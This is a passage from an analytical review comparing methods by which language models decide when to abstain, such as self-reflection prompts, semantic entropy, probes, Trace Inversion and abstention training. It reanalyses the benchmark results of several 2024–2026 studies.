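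Measuring agreement among samples doesn't require access to probabilities. Suppose the model answers the coal coke question ten times and gives 28.0 six times, 24.8 three times and 26.0 once. The simplest measure is the share of the most common answer, here 0.6. Semantic entropy also uses the other answers. It groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. That gives 0.90, compared with 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Like P(True), measuring agreement doesn't catch wrong answers that the model firmly favors.

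A trained verifier needs examples of answers labelled right or wrong. It can be a small language model that reads the question and the draft answer, or a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the answering model's internal activations as it finishes the answer. A probe also needs access to those activations.

### Reviewers and challengers

Feng and colleagues, whose study supplied the true/false prompt in the coal coke example, proposed two other methods. In the cooperative method, reviewers comment on the draft, and a judge reads their comments and picks "True" or "False". The reviewers can be other models or the same model prompted several times. In the single-model version, the model writes three passages of background knowledge, one each on facts, common sense and mathematics. It then reviews the draft using each passage and acts as judge. This version is a longer form of self-reflection,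 with eight calls to the model instead of two.

The competitive method tests how easily the model changes its draft answer. A program obtains a paragraph supporting a different answer and asks the question again with that paragraph in the prompt. It does this for three alternative answers and abstains if the model changes its answer in most cases.

Two of the published examples show how these methods can fail. In the first, a model correctly answered that Chino kills Tony at the end of the film *West Side Story*, but two of the three reviewers gave Bernardo as the answer, and the judge rejected the draft. In the second, a model chose 24 hours as the length of a day on the Moon instead of the correct 29 Earth days. The model kept this answer after being shown a paragraph arguing for "about 18 years", so the challenge counted in favour of the wrong answer.

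### The 2024 comparison

Feng and colleagues compared these methods with eleven baselines on three models of the time: Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT. They tested the models on MMLU, Knowledge Crosswords (linking several facts), Hellaswag (common sense) and a task of identifying propaganda tactics in news articles.

Prompting methods, including reflection, had a headline mean abstain accuracy of 0.475, compared with 0.595 for methods that apply a tuned threshold to a confidence score. The prompting average pools three prompts: one asks whether the draft is true, one asks whether the model needs more information, and one has the model answer a multiple-choice question without seeing the options and then check whether its answer is among them. Averaged over the published results, the true/false prompt scored 0.51 and the other two 0.45 and 0.47. The two headline averages also cover different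 mixtures of models, because most of the threshold results for LLaMA2-70B are missing.

Across the eight combinations of model and dataset with results for both methods, the true/false prompt averaged 0.53 and token probability averaged 0.59. The whole difference came from Mistral-7B, where the prompt scored 0.42 and token probability scored 0.55. With ChatGPT, the prompt scored slightly higher. The table gives ChatGPT's abstain accuracy. The study does not report scores for never and always abstaining, so these are calculated from its other measures.

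| Method | MMLU | Crosswords | Hellaswag | Propaganda | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Always abstain | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| True/false verdict | 0.630 | 0.641 | 0.701 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Token probability | 0.715 | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.625 | 0.632 |
| Stated confidence, tuned threshold | 0.690 | 0.601 | 0.672 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
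| Agreement among five samples | 0.743 | 0.622 | 0.688 | 0.440 | 0.623 |
| Fine-tuning to abstain | 0.748 | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| Cooperative, one model | 0.726 | 0.646 | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.688 |
| Competitive | 0.602 | 0.441 | 0.490 | 0.670 | 0.551 |

(The table omits the cooperative method with several models. Its published scores on the propaganda task imply that ChatGPT would get 67% of the questions right, while every other row implies about 40% or less, so they probably contain an error.)

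The true/false prompt performed about as well as the other methods that involve no training, but none of them did much better than a fixed policy of answering every question in a dataset or none. Choosing the better of those two options for each dataset would give a mean score of 0.645, almost exactly the score for reflection. On MMLU, reflection did worse than never abstaining because only 39% of its abstentions prevented an error, and it needed 50% to break even.

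The weaker models did even worse. Mistral-7B accepted about 88% of its draft answers on Knowledge Crosswords, although only 11% of all its drafts were right, and scored 0.203. Refusing every question would have scored 0.889. Reflection beat both always answering and always refusing in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The three collaborative methods were hardly better, each doing so in four or five.

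Feng and colleagues report that their methods beat every baseline in nine of the twelve combinations by reliable accuracy, which does not account for how many questions a method answers. By abstain accuracy, they do so in only six. Coverage (the share of questions a method answers), calculated from the published scores, explains the difference.

| Method, with ChatGPT | Coverage, MMLU | Reliable accuracy, MMLU | Coverage, Hellaswag | Reliable accuracy, Hellaswag |
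|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false verdict | 67% | 0.752 | 74% | 0.754 |
| Token probability | 77% | 0.774 | 56% | 0.750 |
| Agreement among five samples | 80% | 0.766 | 73% | 0.749 |
| Cooperative, one model | 64% | 0.841 | 46% | 0.878 |
| Competitive | 34% | 0.947 | 20% | 0.939 |

The competitive method reached 0.947 on MMLU by answering only a third of the questions, and a stricter threshold on another signal might have chosen them just as well. The competitive method also abstained on 99.9% of a set of ambiguous questions, compared with 59.3% for the true/false prompt. Every question in that set called for abstention, so a method that refuses everything would have scored 100%.

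Whether reflection or token probability works better depends on the benchmark. On MMLU, token probability answered more questions and got a larger share of them right, while on Hellaswag reflection answered far more at about the same accuracy. The clearest gain came on MMLU, where the single-model cooperative method answered nearly as many questions as the true/false prompt and was right 9 points more often. The extra background and reviews must therefore have helped ChatGPT choose which drafts to accept. The cooperative method's mean abstain accuracy was also higher with both of the other models, so results from a one-line prompt understate how much reflection could help these models.

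### A verdict against a tuned threshold

The comparison also handicaps reflection by not tuning a threshold for it. Token probability and stated confidence each had a threshold tuned on about 1,000 labelled questions from the same dataset (231 for propaganda). The true/false prompt had to use the model's choice of letter, which discards any useful ranking of drafts whose probability of "False" falls on the same side of 0.5. The program recorded this probability to measure calibration for some methods, so a tuned version of reflection would have been easy to add.

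A threshold can fit the questions it was tuned on and fail on others. Even with a threshold tuned on Hellaswag questions, token probability scored lower on Hellaswag than never abstaining. Fine-tuning ChatGPT to abstain produced the best mean in the first table, but moving such a model to another dataset cut its abstain accuracy by up to 33.8%. A reflection prompt needs no labelled questions, so it can't overfit to them, but its built-in threshold may not suit new questions any better.

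In their survey, Wen and colleagues call self-evaluation effective but note that models struggle with it. Both descriptions fit these results, depending on the model and on whether a program uses the probability or only the verdict.

### Did the model answer the question it was asked?

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, start from the idea that a model often goes wrong by silently changing the question. Their method, Trace Inversion, has three steps:

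1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The model sees only the reasoning and reconstructs the question it must have come from.
3. Three tests compare the reconstruction with the original, and the program abstains if most of them find a mismatch.

One test computes a similarity score between the original and the reconstruction, another asks the model whether both have the same framing, intent and context, and the third uses a separate safety model to check whether the reconstruction is grounded in the original.

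In one example, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer. When gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the question from its own reasoning, it produced one about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which invites a stereotype. Similarly, if a model assumed a weight for the dog in the prednisone question, that weight should appear in the reconstruction, whereas a true/false prompt would miss the assumption. The method seems less likely to catch a false belief about coal coke, since the reasoning could still lead back to the right question.

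The table gives mean abstain accuracy over nine datasets. The cooperative and competitive methods here both use a single model.

| Method | phi-4 | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false verdict | 0.506 | 0.560 | 0.591 | 0.563 |
| Token probability | 0.484 | 0.538 | 0.603 | 0.606 |
| Stated confidence | 0.491 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.587 |
| Cooperative | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.604 | 0.611 |
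| Competitive | 0.519 | 0.624 | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| Trace Inversion | 0.702 | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.762 |

The five older methods all averaged between 0.54 and 0.58 across the four models. Reflection did better than token probability on two models and worse on the other two. The cooperative method no longer had a clear advantage over the one-line prompt, though it needed four times as many calls.

Trace Inversion scored best in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage was largest on the three of the nine datasets that include questions with no determinate answer. Each subject area has one such dataset. The next table shows how much lower abstain accuracy was on those datasets than on the others in the same area.

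| Method | Mathematics and knowledge | Comprehension | Bias and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false verdict | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Mean of the five older methods | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Trace Inversion | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Defective questions may not explain the whole gap, because the datasets differ in other ways. Still, the pattern is consistent with the weakness of asking only whether an answer is true.

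Trace Inversion is itself a kind of self-reflection. Using only the model's own comparison of the two questions, it averaged 0.694, compared with 0.555 for the true/false prompt on the same models. If these figures are sound, what the model is asked to check matters more than whether it checks its own work.

The figures leave some doubt, however, because Gourabathina and colleagues do not report coverage or the score for never abstaining. Their two measures only loosely limit what that missing score could be. For gpt-oss-120b on grade-school mathematics, Trace Inversion had an abstain accuracy of 0.851 and a reliable accuracy of 0.941. Those scores are possible whether the model got 15% or 95% of the problems right. At 95%, answering every problem would have beaten Trace Inversion.

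On MMLU, phi-4 scored 0.379 with reflection but would have scored at least 0.46 by never abstaining. On grade-school mathematics, its reflection scores imply that it got at most 46% of the problems right, far below the 76% that Huang and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in 2023. Accuracy this low suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring, which might affect the methods unequally.

Trace Inversion depends on written reasoning, which the baselines did not use, so better answers alone could have raised its scores. Gourabathina and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the baselines a step-by-step prompt, which lowered their abstain accuracy by 2.6% on average. The limit of 1,024 tokens per reply may have cut some of that reasoning short.

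### Looking for conflicting perspectives

With a true/false prompt, a model judges one draft, so it can miss conflicting knowledge that the draft does not mention. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models, "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" All three answered Quasimodo, the character in Victor Hugo's novel. When the prompt directed them to written records, they gave other valid answers, which suggests that no single answer is right without more context.

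Their method, aspect-based causal abstention, looks for such conflicts. Two copies of the model debate which perspectives, or aspects, bear on the question and how much weight each deserves. For each aspect, the model writes two lines of reasoning and four answers. A formula from causal inference then turns the probabilities of those answers into a measure of how much to trust that aspect. The method abstains if the answers from different aspects clearly conflict, or if together they amount to "I don't know". Otherwise it combines them.

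Three of the study's baselines use reflection. In SelfCheckGPT, the model judges five of its own samples, and the program averages the verdicts. In the other two, a judge reads three reviews of a draft, either in one language or in several, as in the multilingual method described earlier. The table gives GPT-4.1's results, in percent, on an MMLU test where half of the questions are unanswerable.

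| Method | Correct, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 85.8 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 77.2 | 57.4 | 67.3 |
| Three reviews | 74.1 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| Three reviews in other languages | 77.6 | 59.0 | 68.3 |
| Aspect-based abstention | 87.0 | 52.2 | 69.6 |

The methods based on reflection caught more of the unanswerable questions than the aspect-based method did, but lost about a tenth of the correct answers. The aspect-based method lost none, and it led the three reviews overall by 9 questions out of 999.

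The aspect-based method's advantage was much larger on TruthfulQA, where it scored 91.4% overall, compared with 84% to 85% for the three baselines and 83.8% for the direct prompt. On KUQ, a set of questions that tests whether models recognise the limits of knowledge, the aspect-based method scored 76.8%, while none of the baselines improved on the direct prompt's 74.8%. None of the baselines was the plain true/false prompt, so the study does not show how that prompt would have performed.

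The new method also benefited from tuned thresholds, which Nguyen and colleagues chose after testing several values on 200 questions sampled from the same four datasets. Accuracy on that sample ranged from 55% to 71.5%, depending on the values. With the strictest setting, the method abstained on 88% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 40% of the answerable ones correctly. With the most permissive setting, it abstained on 28% of the unanswerable questions and answered 57% of the answerable ones correctly. A developer who used the default thresholds on different questions could lose much of the reported gain.

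### Training against prompting

Training can change both how a model answers and when it abstains. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on examples of reasoning and abstention, then with reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 point for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question. On an unanswerable question, it earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing.

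They compared the result with results from prompts that contained five worked examples, one of which was unanswerable. The table gives percentages, and its last column gives the signal-detection measure, calculated for this report from abstentions on the two kinds of question.

| Model | Correct, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
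| Qwen 3B, default prompt | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | −0.43 |
| Qwen 3B, five examples | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3B, fine-tuned on examples | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 0.99 |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 1.30 |
| Qwen 32B, default prompt | 71.9 | 11.5 | 56.9 | 1.37 |
| Qwen 32B, five examples | 70.8 | 15.0 | 66.2 | 1.45 |

Abstain-R1 recognised many more unanswerable questions than the original 3B model, but adding five examples to the original model's prompt achieved most of that gain without any training. Compared with the model given five examples, Abstain-R1 had a correct abstention rate 9 points higher, fewer needless abstentions and higher accuracy. Adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning raised correct abstentions by 16 points, but also raised needless ones from 17.3% to 20.4%. The original model's correct abstention rate of 9.4% may be partly due to format, since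 the study counted only an "I don't know" given in a set form, and on another benchmark the same model abstained on 82.3% of unanswerable questions. The examples may therefore have taught it the required form as well as when to abstain. With a 7B model, adding the examples left the correct abstention rate at about 46%.

Prompting a larger model may be the better choice when one is available. The 32B model, prompted with five examples, abstained on nearly as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1 and answered far more of the answerable ones correctly. Liang and colleagues compared training against prompting with worked examples, but did not test a reflection prompt that asks the model to assess itself. Their fixed labels also penalise well-judged abstentions on answerable questions.

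### Better answers or better abstentions?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare training with separate confidence scores more fairly, by making each method answer the same share of questions. They also split the remaining error rate into parts. Let e be the original model's error rate when it answers everything, k the coverage, and p the share of abstentions on questions the original model would have got wrong. Let g be the net number of wrong answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. The error rate among answered questions is then

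e/k − g − p(1 − k)/k.

In the 100-question example, e is 0.40, k is 0.70, p is 0.667 and g is 0. The error rate is 0.571 − 0.286, or 0.286, which matches the 20 wrong answers out of 70. If training turns five of those wrong answers into correct ones, the error rate drops to 0.214, but the model is no better at deciding when to abstain.

This analysis was applied to TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions in between. The tests covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model had got wrong. Without TruthRL training, the figure was 59.5% when models used the probability of their draft as a confidence score, and 84.6% when they used semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from better answers.

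The next table gives average error rates in percent. Each column uses the coverage of a different model trained to abstain. R-Tuning teaches a model to say whether it is sure of its answer, and UCPO is a more recent method related to TruthRL.

| Method | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage | At UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to abstain | 29.0 | 26.9 | 32.0 |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 23.6 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
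| Original model, probe | 24.8 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| Training for accuracy, semantic entropy | 22.8 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Training for accuracy, probe | 20.9 | 26.0 | 22.6 |

Even the original models made fewer errors than R-Tuning and UCPO when a program used semantic entropy or a probe to choose which answers to show. They matched TruthRL only after being trained for accuracy. A model trained only to answer well, with a probe to decide when to abstain, performed best overall. A developer can also adjust its coverage by moving the probe's threshold. With TruthRL, each change to the reward for abstention required a new training run, and raising that reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

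This study uses the stronger form of reflection, a probability with an adjustable threshold. P(True) ranked answers better than the draft's own probability did, so it gave fewer errors across the range of coverage. But the probe performed well more consistently, and semantic entropy did best in some combinations. Training for accuracy can also weaken self-evaluation. For Llama 3.1 8B, it often substantially lowered the AUROC of P(True), semantic entropy and draft probability, while a probe refitted after training still performed well. Developers who train a model for accuracy should therefore retest its self-assessments before relying on an old threshold.

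### What the extra accuracy costs

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they add per question. The table counts calls to the main model after its first draft, based on the steps each study describes.

| Method | Extra calls per question | Labelled questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 | For the threshold |
| Probe | 0, plus a small classifier | For training and the threshold |
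| True/false verdict | 1 | None |
| Stated confidence, tuned threshold | 1 | For the threshold |
| Trace Inversion | 2, plus two other models | Perhaps, for the similarity test |
| Agreement among samples | 5 to 10 | For the threshold |
| Competitive, multiple-choice questions | 6 | None |
| Cooperative, one model | 7 | None |
| Aspect-based abstention | About 24 | For the thresholds |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because a verdict can be a single token while a background passage or a line of reasoning may take hundreds. Compute also depends on the size of the model. Feng and colleagues point out that a few reviewers with 7 billion parameters each add little to the compute used by a model with hundreds of billions. However, such small reviewers may not catch the larger model's errors, which are often the hardest to detect.

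Making more calls did not reliably improve decisions. Nguyen and colleagues tested several older methods on 200 questions with GPT-4.1, giving them about as many calls as their own method, which used 24.9 per question. Doubling SelfCheckGPT from 11 calls to 21 changed its accuracy from 64.9% to 64.4%. Increasing the number of reviews from 3 to 20 raised accuracy from 65.9% to 66.9% in one language and from 64.7% to 65.9% in several. The aspect-based method scored 71.5%, but they appear to have chosen its settings on the same questions, and the standard error with 200 questions is about 3 points. A lighter version with about 12 calls scored 68.7%, within sampling error of the three reviews, which needed only 5 calls.
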